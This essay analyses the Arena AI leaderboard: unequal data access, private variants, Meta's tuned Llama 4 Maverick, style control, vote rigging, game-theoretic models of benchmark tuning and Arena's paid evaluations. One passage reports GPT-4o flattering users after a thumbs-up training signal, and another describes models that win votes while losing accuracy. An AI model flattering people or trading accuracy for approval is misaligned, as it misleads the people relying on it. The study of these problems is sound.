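LMArena objected that the researchers had put open models at 8.8% by leaving out open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma, and said the correct figure was 40.9%. In the current version of the paper, the two open groups add up to 38.6%, so little of that dispute remains. The average proprietary model received about 1.7 times as much data as the average open one. The gap between OpenAI and a university is much larger, partly because large developers enter more models.

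### How often Arena shows each model

A model's sampling rate is the share of a day's battles in which it appears. Singh and colleagues measured these rates with the script they used to find private variants. An unreleased Google model appeared in 52 of the script's 152 battles on 31 January 2025, and OpenAI's new GPT-4.5 appeared in 34 of 100 on 28 February, a rate of about 34% in both cases. The script found only one model from Reka, a startup, and its rate never rose above 3.3%, or 5 of 151 battles.

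These are the highest daily rates from small samples. When a model appears in 34 of 100 battles, its true rate could be from about 25% to 44%. Google also had 25 models in the sample and Reka had one, so Google had many more chances of an unusually high day. Even so, chance is very unlikely to explain a tenfold difference.

LMArena says it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, because visitors enjoy the site more that way. In its April 2026 policy, Arena said it might show some models more often, such as new and leading ones. Some of the researchers' counts fit this explanation. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, then almost a year old, peaked at 1.7%, below every model from the non-profit Allen AI. DeepSeek-V3 and Microsoft's phi-4, both new models with public weights, reached about 13%. But Allen AI's OLMo 2 32B was also new in March 2025 and peaked at 3.3%, although the script had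 little time to observe it.

Arena's reweighting of battles may keep the scores unbiased, but a model that appears ten times as often still brings its developer ten times as many prompts. Unreleased models can also take up much of the traffic, since Arena's policy reserves only 20% of battles for pairs of public models.

A model that Arena stops showing brings its developer no new data. Singh and colleagues counted 205 inactive models out of 243. These had averaged ten or fewer battles between 3 March and 23 April 2025, although Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. They describe all 205 as silently removed and say that 64% of the silently removed models were open. That would be 131 open models, but they count only 124 in total. Their figures are consistent if about 170 of the 205 were silently removed and Arena had officially retired the rest.

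About 88% of open-weight models and 89% of open-source models had become inactive, compared with 80% of proprietary ones. Arena's rules at the time allowed it to retire a model after 3,000 votes if its series had two newer models "and/or" more than three developers offered a better model at the same price or less. The researchers objected that outsiders could not check this rule, particularly because Arena offered many of the models for free. In its reply, Arena promised to mark retired models clearly. LMArena's 2025 policy set 15 June as the start date for public listing, and Arena now directs readers to a list on the software site GitHub.

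### Whether the data raise scores

Singh and colleagues tested the value of Arena data by training three copies of a small Cohere model with 7 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. Arena battles made up none of the training examples for one copy, 30% for another and 70% for the third. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks. All three copies had the same amount of training.

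Each copy then answered the 500 English prompts in ArenaHard, a test that Arena's team built from difficult prompts on the site. For each prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4o picked the better of two answers, one from the copy and one from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects. The third column below shows the win rates converted into score gaps with Arena's formula.

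| Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Equivalent gap to Llama | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | −205 points | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | −51 | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | −1 | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, and most of the gain came from the first 30%. Singh and colleagues did not try to find the best training settings, and they suspect that some large developers have five to ten times as much Arena data as the study used. They conclude that the gains are specific to Arena, since the MMLU results stayed flat or fell slightly.

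MMLU is a weak test of that conclusion. A multiple-choice exam doesn't measure how clear or helpful a model's replies are, so a model could become much more useful in conversation without scoring any higher. A fourth copy trained on ordinary conversations from another source would have been a better comparison. If it had improved as much on ArenaHard, the benefit would have come from training on conversations in general rather than from anything specific to Arena.

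LMArena replied that the experiment isn't evidence about Arena itself, because ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts scored by a machine judge instead of human voters. The researchers had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But a correlation across existing models doesn't guarantee that a gain on one ranking will carry over to the other. Arena also reported in September 2026 that machine judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do. GPT-4o, the judge in this experiment, wasn't scoring its own answers, but if the Arena examples included replies from OpenAI's models, the training may have taught Cohere's model to write more like GPT-4o.

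Arena has since published more direct evidence that its data can raise scores with human voters. In October 2026, its researchers described training image generators on 5 million Arena votes, combined with rewards for meeting explicit criteria. One of the models, FLUX.2-dev, rose to second place in Arena's live text-to-image ranking. People decide that ranking, so the objection to ArenaHard doesn't apply. But part of the gain may have come from the explicit criteria, and the result may not carry over to text.

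A developer could also try to prepare for particular prompts. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-question conversations that reached Cohere's models between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing duplicates shrank the set by 20% on average, and by 26.5% in March 2025. Arena similarly said in 2026 that about 80% of its daily queries are new. Memorised replies help only when old prompts come back later. About 7% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January, or 9% including close variations, so memorised replies would help in only a small share of battles. Open-ended prompts also have no official answer to memorise.

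Learning what kinds of things visitors ask is probably more useful. A developer can apply this knowledge without training on the prompts, for example by changing the balance of subjects in its other training data. Such changes help customers who resemble Arena's visitors, but many customers will not. Singh and colleagues mention a sample of 33,000 Arena conversations with dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer. They also note that Arena limited prompts to 12,000 characters, which ruled out many long documents. A model could therefore rise in Arena's ranking without getting better at reviewing contracts.

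### Llama 4 Maverick

In the best-documented case of tuning for Arena's voters, Meta entered a customised version of Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 instead of the one it released. The launch announcement, which Willison reproduced in *Llama 4*, gave an Arena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version". According to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), that score put Maverick in second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta disclosed in the small print of its documents that it had optimised this version for conversation.

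Arena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the chat version's battles. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the chat version wrote long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. By 12 April the downloadable version had joined the ranking in 32nd place. However, a low rank did not necessarily mean a bad model. Score gaps between neighbouring models were small, and The Decoder points out that Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked below some older models.

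The difference between 2nd and 32nd place suggests how much tuning can achieve, though the two versions may have differed in other ways. Luck in choosing among Meta's 27 private variants would typically explain only about 13 points. When Arena adjusted for length and formatting, the chat version fell only from 2nd place to 5th. Its remaining advantage could have come from better conversation or from features the adjustment missed, such as emoticons.

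A Meta spokesperson told The Verge that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that this one also performed well on Arena. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's work on generative AI, denied a separate rumour that the company had trained its models on test questions. He said early problems in running the models caused the uneven quality that users noticed. The Verge judged that Meta had not explicitly broken Arena's rules.

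Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, as Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* reported in January 2026. He was speaking about Llama 4's benchmarks in general, and his remarks don't contradict Al-Dahle's denial about test questions. But Meta did use one model for a benchmark and another for something else with Maverick.

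Willison quotes Arena's promise to update its policies because of the episode. Arena's current policy allows a listing before release only if the public will be able to use the model within two weeks. The developer must also confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it plans to release. If the released model differs, Arena removes the entry until it can retest the model.

These rules would now exclude a special version that Meta did not plan to release. The April 2026 policy still let developers choose a system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's first message. The October version no longer includes the sentence allowing this. Neither version stops a developer from tuning a model to please Arena's voters if it releases that same model to its customers.

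### What voters reward besides correctness

Voters may prefer an answer because it is long or well laid out, even if another is just as accurate. In August 2024 LMSYS introduced style control to separate these effects from the rest of a model's strength. It adds four features to the Bradley–Terry calculation: an answer's length and its numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. In simplified form,

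log-odds that A beats B = (β_A − β_B) + γ₁d₁ + γ₂d₂ + γ₃d₃ + γ₄d₄

Here β is the logarithm of a model's strength, each d is the difference between the two answers in one feature, and each γ measures how much that feature sways voters. The computer estimates the βs and γs together from the votes.

Suppose model A usually writes longer answers than model B and wins 60% of their battles, which is a gap of 70 points. Answer lengths vary from prompt to prompt, so the calculation can compare battles in which A's answer was much longer with battles in which both answers were about the same length. If A wins only half of the battles with similar lengths, the calculation attributes its advantage to length and the adjusted gap falls to zero.

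A longer answer may win because it covers something the shorter one left out, and style control would then remove some of the credit it deserves. Style control also adjusts only for features that someone has thought to measure. The *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking from Scale AI that adjusts for loading time as well as length and formatting. Developers can still benefit from style wherever people use the unadjusted ranking, as the betting exchanges do.

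Arena later extended the method to tone after noticing that newer models seemed more emotionally expressive. *Sentiment Control* counts emojis and classifies answers on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Chen, Chiang and colleagues (2025) caution in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* that this analysis is observational. If good answers also tend to be cheerful, the analysis could attribute the effect of quality to tone.

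Flattery means telling people what they want to hear, for example by agreeing with a mistaken claim. A visitor who believes the claim may well vote for the answer that agrees with her. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made ChatGPT flatter its users. OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the influence of the signal that limited flattery. Training on Arena votes could have a similar effect, though perhaps a weaker one, because Arena's visitors also see a second answer, which may point out the mistake.

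In July 2026 Arena introduced an optional ranking that combines votes with fact-checking. Its software picks battles at random, extracts the claims it can check on the web, and uses AI search agents to estimate how likely each claim is to be true. The answer whose claims have the higher average likelihood wins the factual comparison. By that month the software had checked more than 1.3 million claims from about 130,000 text battles and rated about 87% of them true.

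The check found only a weak positive relationship between a model's popularity with voters and its accuracy. Most of the models that voters liked best lost points as Arena gave more weight to facts. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, which came tenth in the ordinary text ranking in early September, was among those that fell heavily, while OpenAI's models mostly rose or held steady. Arena suggests one reason is that a long answer full of facts can look thorough and win the vote while introducing errors. The results mean that a developer training on votes alone would have little protection against losing accuracy by accident, though they don't show that any developer deliberately gave up accuracy for votes.

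### Rigging the vote

Someone could also raise a model's rank by posing as many voters. Singh and colleagues cite several studies, including one by Huang and colleagues (2025), which showed that an attacker can cheaply work out which model wrote an anonymous answer and then vote for a favourite. Asking the models for their names would void the vote, but an attacker might recognise a model's style. A developer would have a head start because it knows how its own model writes, and Arena tells it the model's codename and when testing begins. Arena's defences include checking for bots, limiting votes from each internet address and looking for suspicious voting patterns. The studies show that rigging is possible but not that any developer has done it, and Singh and colleagues did not investigate rigging themselves.

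## Why developers do not hold back while they stay

A developer that stays on Arena still has to decide how hard to compete there. It can build the model it thinks best and accept its rank, or put money and staff into raising that rank, for instance by testing dozens of variants or training on what voters prefer. If every developer tunes its models equally hard, they all spend the money and the ranks end up roughly where they began. Developers might therefore all prefer a truce in which nobody tunes for rank. But a truce is harder to keep than a joint exit, because a developer that expects everyone else to observe it has a reason to break it.

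### A truce that nobody would keep

Suppose two developers are equally strong, and tuning for Arena raises a model's rank without making the model more useful. The table shows their payoffs in arbitrary units, with the first developer's payoff listed first.

| | Second holds back | Second tunes |
|---|---|---|
| **First holds back** | 0, 0 | −3, 2 |
| **First tunes** | 2, −3 | −1, −1 |

If only one developer tunes, it gains 2, because the higher rank brings in more than the tuning costs. Its rival loses customers and attention worth 3. If both tune, neither moves ahead and each loses the 1 it spent on tuning.

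Each developer is better off tuning, whatever the other does. If the rival holds back, tuning gives 2 instead of 0, and if the rival tunes, it gives −1 instead of −3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both tune and get −1, although both would have got 0 by holding back. Clones can create the same problem, since their advantage cancels out when every developer enters them.

The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Reiter (2025), in *good leaderboards gamed*, argues that developers have strong incentives to chase leaderboard positions because these are "worth real money", especially from investors, but gives no estimate of the amount. If a higher rank earned developers less than they spent on tuning, they would hold back even without a truce.

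Joint restraint would not hold by itself, because each developer is just as tempted to tune its models for Arena when all the others are holding back. A joint exit would hold, because in the exit game nobody gains by coming back after everyone has left.

### What it would take to enforce restraint

Developers that want to leave together mainly need to believe each other's promises, because each would then want to keep its own. A pledge to stay but hold back on tuning also needs a penalty. In the table, a developer always gains 2 by tuning, so the expected penalty has to be more than 2. If outsiders catch one case in four, the penalty for each case caught has to be more than 8.

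Anyone can see whether a model is on the leaderboard, but developers train their models in private, so it is hard to catch a developer training its model for the leaderboard. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) distinguishes training on the test set, in which a model learns from the actual questions, from training on the test task, in which a developer prepares it for the kind of question and the method of scoring. The paper points out that the second is hard to detect and that benchmark rules often do not forbid it. On Arena it is also hard to define, because a developer that teaches its model to write clearer answers both improves its product and pleases voters.

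Developers compete launch after launch, so rivals could punish tuning themselves. Suppose each holds back until it catches the other tuning, and from then on both always tune. Let q be the chance of being caught, and let δ be the weight that a developer gives to the next launch compared with this one, where 1 would mean that it cares equally about both. Tuning once gains 2 now. If the rival notices, it costs 1 at every later launch, so holding back is worthwhile if

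q × δ / (1 − δ) ≥ 2

If detection is certain, developers will hold back only if δ, the weight they give the future, is at least 0.67. If the chance of detection is one in four, δ has to be at least 0.89, and if it is one in ten, at least 0.95. Frequent launches help because the punishment arrives sooner. But a developer that badly needs one good launch to raise money will give the future much less weight than these thresholds require.

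The calculation also leaves out several things that would make a truce fragile. A rival's sudden rise may come from a better model rather than a broken promise, and a false accusation would end the truce for no reason. With eleven developers instead of two, a single defector is enough to restart the race, and the others cannot punish it without also hurting those that kept their word. New companies also keep joining the ranking without having agreed to the truce.

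Public exposure works best when outsiders can compare two versions of a model, as they could with Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. A developer that sells the same model it tuned for the leaderboard gives them no second version to compare.

Another approach is to look for models that do better on tests their developers care about than on other tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares estimates of models' capabilities from benchmarks for which leading developers had published results with estimates from benchmarks for which they had not. It found no statistically significant evidence that developers optimise for the first group or choose strategically which scores to report. That may mean there is less tuning than critics suspect, but the comparison would miss tuning that raised scores in both groups. A truce also needs a test that can identify a single offender, not just an average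 across the industry.

### A race that never settles

The table gives each developer only two choices. Chen and colleagues let developers choose how much to tune, and ask whether the competition ever comes to rest. Their game has two stages. The designer of a benchmark first commits to a way of evaluating models, without knowing how good the models are. The developers, who do know, then choose their effort at the same time. Developer i's payoff is

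U_i = R(rank of i) − c(e_i)

where R is the reward for a rank, e_i is the effort spent on tuning for this benchmark and c(e_i) is its cost. The rank depends on a score v(θ_i, e_i), which rises with the model's true quality θ_i and with effort, though each further step of effort adds less. Chen and colleagues also assume that it gets no easier for a weaker model to catch a stronger one as the target score rises.

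If such a game has a stable outcome, in which no developer wants to change its effort, the ranking follows true quality and no developer tunes. The last-placed developer gains nothing from effort that doesn't raise its rank, so it makes none. The developer above it can then keep its place without effort, so it makes none either, and the same reasoning applies to each developer up the ranking.

That outcome exists only if passing the model directly above would cost each developer at least as much as the extra reward. Otherwise, no stable outcome exists. Suppose first place is worth 10 more than second, each point of score costs 1, and A's model is 4 points ahead of B's before either developer spends anything. B spends slightly more than 4 and takes the lead. A spends a little to regain it, and they keep outbidding each other until A has spent 6. B would now have to spend more than 10 to win,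 so it gives up and spends nothing. A no longer needs to spend 6, so it stops too, which makes it worthwhile for B to start again.

The proof covers only developers that settle on a definite level of effort. It does not rule out an equilibrium in which they choose their effort at random, although the paper's abstract states without qualification that no equilibrium exists. The proof also treats the game as a single round, while real developers submit models repeatedly.

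Applied to Arena, the result suggests that developers hold back when their models are far apart and tune them when they are close, as the leading models are. The top of the table is especially unstable when most of the prize goes to the winner. Rewards that decline smoothly from rank to rank weaken the temptation to tune.

Qiu, Yu and Xu (2026), in *On Benchmark Hacking in ML Contests*, view large prizes more favourably. In their model of machine-learning contests, entrants below a certain level of ability always put effort into gaming the test and those above it do not, and giving a larger share of the rewards to the top entrants can improve the outcome. A later version, *Performance Manipulation* (2026), describes the gaming as trial and error, with many submissions and no real solution to the underlying problem. The two models probably give different results about prizes because Chen and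 colleagues hold quality fixed, so a larger prize can only lead to more tuning, while Qiu and colleagues study how entrants divide their effort, so a larger prize can also lead to better work.

### Tuning every model before the test

Chen and colleagues study a remedy called tune-before-test, in which the designer trains every submitted model on the same benchmark-specific examples before scoring it. Because this training has diminishing returns, models that developers had already prepared gain little from it, while the others catch up. Further tuning then raises a model's score so slowly that trying to overtake a competitor is no longer worthwhile.

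They illustrated this with five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model on Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. They used size as a stand-in for quality, trained each model for up to 3,000 steps of eight examples, and fitted a curve to its accuracy. Without any common tuning, 18 extra steps could change the order of two models. After 500 common steps, the second-largest model would have needed 5,890 extra steps to catch up with the largest. After 3,000 common steps, changing the order of any two models would have taken at least 384,668 extra steps.

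The last figure extrapolates far beyond the 3,000 steps that Chen and colleagues ran, so it is better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size. A designer may need far less tuning, however. They calculate that if moving up a place were worth 1,000 steps of effort to a developer, about four common steps would deter developers even for the pair of models hardest to keep in order.

Arena could not easily copy this method. The designer must be able to train each model, and most leading developers keep their weights private. Arena also has no fixed test to prepare models for. Chen and colleagues acknowledge further drawbacks, including the extra computing and the risk of measuring how well a model adapts instead of how good it was originally.

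### How much of a benchmark a developer has to train on

How a benchmark combines its parts also affects how hard it is to gain a higher rank. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) treats a benchmark made of many datasets as an election. Each dataset is a voter that ranks the models, and a developer that trains on a dataset is in effect bribing that voter to put its model first. The paper then examines how many datasets a developer would have to train on to win.

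They calculated this for every model on two benchmarks. MMLU, the academic exam, had 57 subjects and 22 models. BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, had 24 tasks and 4,507 models. The table shows how many datasets the median model would have to train on to come first.

| Rule for combining results | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
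| Majority of datasets against each rival | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Average win rate against rivals | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

An average score is easy to raise because large gains in a few subjects can make up for weaker results in the rest. A model that trails the leader by an average of 10 points across 57 subjects needs 570 more points in total, which it can get by gaining about 50 points in each of 12 subjects through training. Average win rate counts only how many rivals a model beats on each dataset, so a huge gain on one dataset is worth no more than narrowly beating every rival on it.

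Gordienko and colleagues also prove that finding the cheapest set of datasets is NP-hard under average win rate, so no known method is fast in every case. That difficulty offers little protection in practice, because ordinary software solved the problem exactly for both benchmarks.

They assume that training on a dataset always produces a perfect score and never harms the model elsewhere, so real rigging would take more work. On the other hand, the median model is usually far from first place, while the developer most likely to cheat already has a model close to it. On MMLU, training on five subjects or fewer would bring three of the 22 models (14%) to first place under average score, and one (5%) under average win rate.

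These counts do not carry over to Arena, which has no fixed datasets and pools its votes into one score. But they are relevant to the truce, because a rule that forces a developer to train on most of a benchmark makes cheating more expensive and easier to detect. A drawback of the rule is that a model's average win rate depends on which other models are in the comparison. This is one reason HELM, an evaluation project that had used win rates, chose average scores for a new ranking in 2025.

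### Whether the race makes models alike

If all developers tune for the same voters, their models might become interchangeable. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, study this with a game in which N developers divide their investment among several capabilities, such as coding and creative writing. Developer i wants to win as many comparisons as possible for its money, so its payoff is

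u_i = 1/(N − 1) · Σ_j Σ_k w_k σ(F_i(x_i)_k − F_j(x_j)_k) − c(Σ_k x_i,k)

The first sum runs over the developer's rivals j and the second over the capabilities k. Here x_i is the developer's investment, F_i describes how well it turns investment into capability, w_k is the weight of capability k in the evaluation, and σ turns a lead in capability into a chance of winning. The last term is the cost of its total investment.

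Developers with the same or nearly the same F can end up with the same mix of strengths, because they benefit from the same investments. They can specialise if each is much better at producing a different capability. In one example from the paper, two developers face two equally weighted capabilities, and each gets four times as much from investing in its strength, a different one for each developer, as in its weakness. In one stable outcome, each invests one unit in its strength and nothing in its weakness. Slightly more investment would then cost 1/18 per unit and return 1/18 in the strong area but only 1/36 in the weak one, so neither developer wants to change. But developers with different talents don't always build different models. In another example, two developers with very different F produce almost identical mixes, because the common weights steer both towards the same capabilities.

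The game from Raman and colleagues can reach a stable outcome because it rewards win rates, which rise gradually as a model improves. The game from Chen and colleagues cannot, because it rewards rank, which changes abruptly. Raman and colleagues show that their game can also become unstable if the evaluation separates close competitors sharply enough. Outsiders who care only about which model is first create that kind of evaluation, even when win rates are nearly equal.

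They compared these ideas with Arena's ratings of 422 models from March 2024 to September 2026, in eight categories such as coding, mathematics and creative writing. The top of the leaderboard has become much more crowded. From July 2024 to September 2026, the gap between the leader and the tenth model shrank by 53%, and the gap to the fiftieth by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader grew 2.4-fold. Developers also improved more in categories where they were further behind. When a developer trailed the best rival by 10 points more in one category than in another, its next leading model typically gained 4.8 points more in the first category.

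Even so, they kept some distinct strengths. Raman and colleagues removed each developer's overall strength and each category's average, and examined what remained. In 29 of the 104 combinations of developer and category, the remainder was positive in every quarter or negative in every quarter. Relative to their overall strength, for example, Cohere's models were consistently better at creative writing, and Anthropic's were consistently weaker on English prompts. Google and Meta had similar profiles, as did OpenAI and Anthropic. These differences grew at first but have since shrunk.

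Usage has also spread across more developers. On OpenRouter, the effective number of developers, which weights each developer by its share of traffic, grew 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. Customers do not seem to be converging on one model, but price and availability also influence what they use.

Raman and colleagues do not claim that Arena caused any of this, and developers would probably copy each other's successes even without a leaderboard. Their method subtracts what all developers have in common, so it cannot detect a change that all of them make, such as making answers longer or more cheerful. Models could therefore sound more and more alike while keeping their relative strengths in coding and writing.

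*Impacts of Aggregation on Model Diversity and Consumer Utility* (Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) gives an example of how competing for wins could make models more alike. Suppose an existing model offers users a value of 5 on each of two tasks, and a newcomer has 12 units of value to divide between them. If the newcomer splits them evenly, it wins 73% of comparisons on both tasks. If it puts everything into one task, it wins 99% there and 1% on the other, for an average of 50%, so a developer that wants wins will split the value evenly, as the existing model does.

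Users who can pick a model for each task would be better off if the new model specialised. With the even split, they get a total value of about 11.5 across the two tasks, because they choose between a 5 and a 6 each time. With the specialist, they get about 17, because they use it for the task it excels at and keep the old model for the other. The example exaggerates the gain by assuming that quality on one task can rise without limit. People who use one chatbot for everything would not benefit.

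The incentive also depends on a developer's strength. A newcomer with only 8 units would win 27% of comparisons by splitting them and 48% by specialising, so a ranking by wins encourages mainly strong developers to build similar models. Similarly, in a simulation in *Market Games for Generative Models* (2026), strong but interchangeable models made a market more uniform, while distinctive newcomers increased diversity and users' welfare. Arena's category rankings may weaken this incentive, because a specialist can come first in one of them.

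### Whether the race is a waste

The restraint dilemma rests on the assumption that tuning does nothing for customers. Arena's defenders can reply that its voters are users, so a model that pleases them is a better product. If so, any developer that tunes gets an added benefit g from the extra customers that a better product would attract even without a published ranking. When both developers tune, each now gets g − 1. If g is below 1, they would still prefer that both hold back. If g is above 1, both do better when they both tune than when they both hold back, so the dilemma disappears.

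A race that costs every developer money can still be good for the public if the money goes into qualities that people value. Similarly, shops in a price war would all like a truce, but it would leave their customers paying more.

How far it does depends on the score. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, model a benchmark that gives each quality k a weight v_k, while society values that quality at w_k. In the simplest case, in which all qualities are equally easy to improve and there is no noise, the developer puts effort v_k into each, and the net gain to society is

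sum of (w_k · v_k − v_k² / 2)

where the second part is the cost of the effort. Suppose users value accuracy at 1 and decorative formatting at 0. A score that rewards only accuracy, with a weight of 1, produces a gain of 0.5. If it also rewards formatting at half that weight, the gain falls to about 0.38. If it rewards both equally, the cost of the formatting cancels the whole benefit of the accuracy. Qualities that do harm, such as flattery, would make the result negative at that weight.

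By this standard, Arena may do better than many exams. Haupt and colleagues compared a standard collection of exam questions with the wishes of 1,500 workers and found that the questions very rarely tested the activities workers most wanted AI to help with or take over. Arena's prompts at least come from people who wanted an answer. But popularity with its voters is only weakly linked to accuracy. Only some of the effort developers spend on pleasing voters improves the product, and no one has measured how much.

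The model also has only one developer, so it leaves out duplicated work. If eleven companies each pay to discover that voters like shorter introductions, the industry pays eleven times for a benefit users gain once. Most competition duplicates work in this way, and companies rarely stop competing because of it.

An agreement to stop all tuning would therefore give up real improvements along with the waste, and developers could not easily say where tuning ends and product work begins. Clones and variants that score well by luck are better targets for an agreement, because they can raise a developer's rank without changing what customers receive, and Arena can count how many models each developer enters.

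## How the leaderboard earns its money

Arena could limit the private testing that contributes to this race, but since September 2025 it has also sold evaluations to the developers it ranks, including some of the largest. Outsiders therefore have reason to ask whether paying developers get better treatment, and developers have reason to ask whether paying gives them more influence over Arena.

### What Arena sells

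The founders had not settled on a business model when they announced the company in 2025. Their announcement said that AI companies wanted neutral, reliable evaluation, and that staying neutral would always be essential to the business. The paid service, AI Evaluations, followed in September. According to LMArena's launch post, a customer gets an analysis of how its model does with Arena's visitors, a representative sample of their feedback and an agreed delivery date. The analysis covers areas such as mathematics, coding and long conversations. *LM Arena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation to become the neutral benchmark* (2026), TBPN Digest's summary of an interview with Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, compares it to a "full body scan".

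Developers also buy a way to improve their models. LMArena's January 2026 funding announcement listed "diverse, fresh, and expert-level data" among the things customers wanted. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (2026) quotes Angelopoulos as saying that Arena competes "for the same dollar" as Mercor, Surge and Scale AI, companies that supply human judgements for training.

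The public ranking and battles remain free. The notes to *LMArena's $1.7B Vision*, an episode of the Latent Space podcast, describe the leaderboard as a charity, in that developers can't pay to get on it or off it. Arena pays to run the models that visitors use for free, which is expensive. The same notes give this as the main use of the first $100 million Arena raised.

In January 2026, The Information named OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft as customers. Other businesses can buy evaluations too, for example to choose a model for their own work. But Sacra infers from the speed of early growth that most revenue came from a few large customers.

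| Funding round | Raised | Valuation | Annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $100 million | About $600 million | No paid product yet |
| January 2026 | $150 million | $1.7 billion | $30 million (December 2025) |
| October 2026 | $200 million | $3.1 billion | $100 million (June 2026) |

The October figures come from *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* and IT之家. Annualised revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so Arena was taking in about $2.5 million a month in December and $8.3 million in June. Arena had not earned $100 million in any year. Customers pay for the battles, votes and prompts they use, and Angelopoulos has acknowledged that this income does not recur the way subscription income does. Sacra adds that developers buy evaluations mainly around launches, so a busy month multiplied by twelve could overstate a year's revenue.

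### Paying the ranker, though not for rank

Developers pay Arena for private evaluations. They don't buy places in the public table, where visitors' votes determine the scores. Arena still has a conflict of interest, because it relies on income from companies whose reputations are affected by its decisions.

Arena decides how often each model appears, whose private tests run first when capacity is short, when to retire an old model and how to respond when a developer breaks the rules. It could use any of these decisions to keep a large customer happy without changing any votes.

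Money could also help a developer's rank without any favour from Arena, because the richest developers would buy the most tests and feedback even if Arena offered the service to everyone at the same price.

Arena's financial interest in its own rules is the hardest to remove. Customers pay by volume, so Arena earns more from a developer that pays to test thirty variants than from one that pays to test three. A limit on variants would therefore reduce Arena's revenue, even if it applied equally to everyone. The size of the loss is unclear. Sacra believes that testing before release brings in a large share of revenue, but Arena's April 2026 policy offers such tests to all developers without mentioning a fee. The launch post promises flexible pricing for nonprofits and open-weight models.

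Some of Arena's shareholders also have a stake in the companies it ranks. Khosla Ventures and Lightspeed co-led the October round. Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI, and Lightspeed led a large investment in Anthropic in 2025. But both funds would lose money if Arena's reputation suffered, and there is no sign that either has tried to influence a score.

### Shopping for a good rating

Credit-rating agencies have had the same problem for longer. They once sold their ratings to investors, but around 1970 they began charging the companies and governments whose debt they rate. Those customers want high ratings. After 2007, when many top-rated mortgage investments failed, economists studied how this arrangement affects ratings.

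Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp showed in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009) that ratings can be too high even if every agency is honest. In their model, an issuer obtains several ratings and discloses only the most favourable. As with private variants on Arena, luck inflates the best result. The better of two equally noisy ratings overstates quality by 0.56 standard errors on average, and the best of five by 1.16. Issuers gain more from shopping when an investment is complex, because agencies nearly agree on simple ones. More competition among agencies makes the bias worse.

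Part of this applies to AI models, since a developer can quote whichever leaderboard ranks its model highest, and each new leaderboard gives it another chance at a high rank. But the developer can't hide the other results as an issuer can, because Arena, Artificial Analysis and LiveBench all publish their tables. A reader who checks all three can see the results the developer left out.

Private testing on Arena is closer to the model, except that the developer chooses among its own variants instead of among raters, so part of its gain can be real.

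Skreta and Veldkamp also considered having investors pay for ratings. That reduced the bias, but so few investors might be willing to pay that no information would be produced. Arena would face a similar difficulty if it charged readers. One subscriber could tell everyone else which model ranked first, and a ranking that few people could see would be worth less to the developers in it.

### Fees now against reputation later

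A rater can also be dishonest. Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro modelled the incentive to inflate ratings in *The Credit Ratings Game* (2012). In their model, a rater learns something about whether an investment is good, and the issuer pays only for a report that it wants to use. The rater can therefore earn a fee now by calling a bad investment good, but if the investment fails, the rater may lose its reputation and the profits that depend on it. They found that raters inflate their ratings more when many investors take them at face value and when failures are rare, as in a boom.

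| Condition | Bond ratings in the model | Arena |
|---|---|---|
| A good result earns the rater more | Yes, because issuers buy only favourable reports | Not directly, because customers pay by volume; an unhappy one can buy less next time |
| The rated party can hide a bad result | Yes | Only for variants it has not released |
| Some readers take results at face value | Yes | Probably, since many see only who is first |
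| Failure exposes a false result | Yes, when an investment defaults | No comparable event |

The first two rows favour Arena, at least for released models, but the last does not. A top-rated investment that defaults is a public embarrassment, but nothing so visible happens when a model that should be fourth is listed second. If Arena gave a model 10 points too many, the model could rise several places. To have an 80% chance of noticing the error, an outsider would need to run about 9,500 battles between that model and one of supposedly equal strength.

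A simplified version of the trade-off shows why the number of customers matters. Let s be the share of Arena's value that depends on one customer, q the chance that outsiders discover a favour to that customer, and d the share of Arena's value that the discovery would destroy. If the customer would otherwise leave, the favour pays when

s > q × d

If discovery would destroy the whole company, a favour to a customer worth 10% of Arena is profitable only when the chance of discovery is below 10%. For a customer worth 30%, the threshold is 30%, and it rises to 60% if discovery would destroy only half of Arena's value. Sacra's inference about a few large customers is therefore worrying if it is right, but nobody outside Arena can calculate s without knowing each customer's share of revenue.

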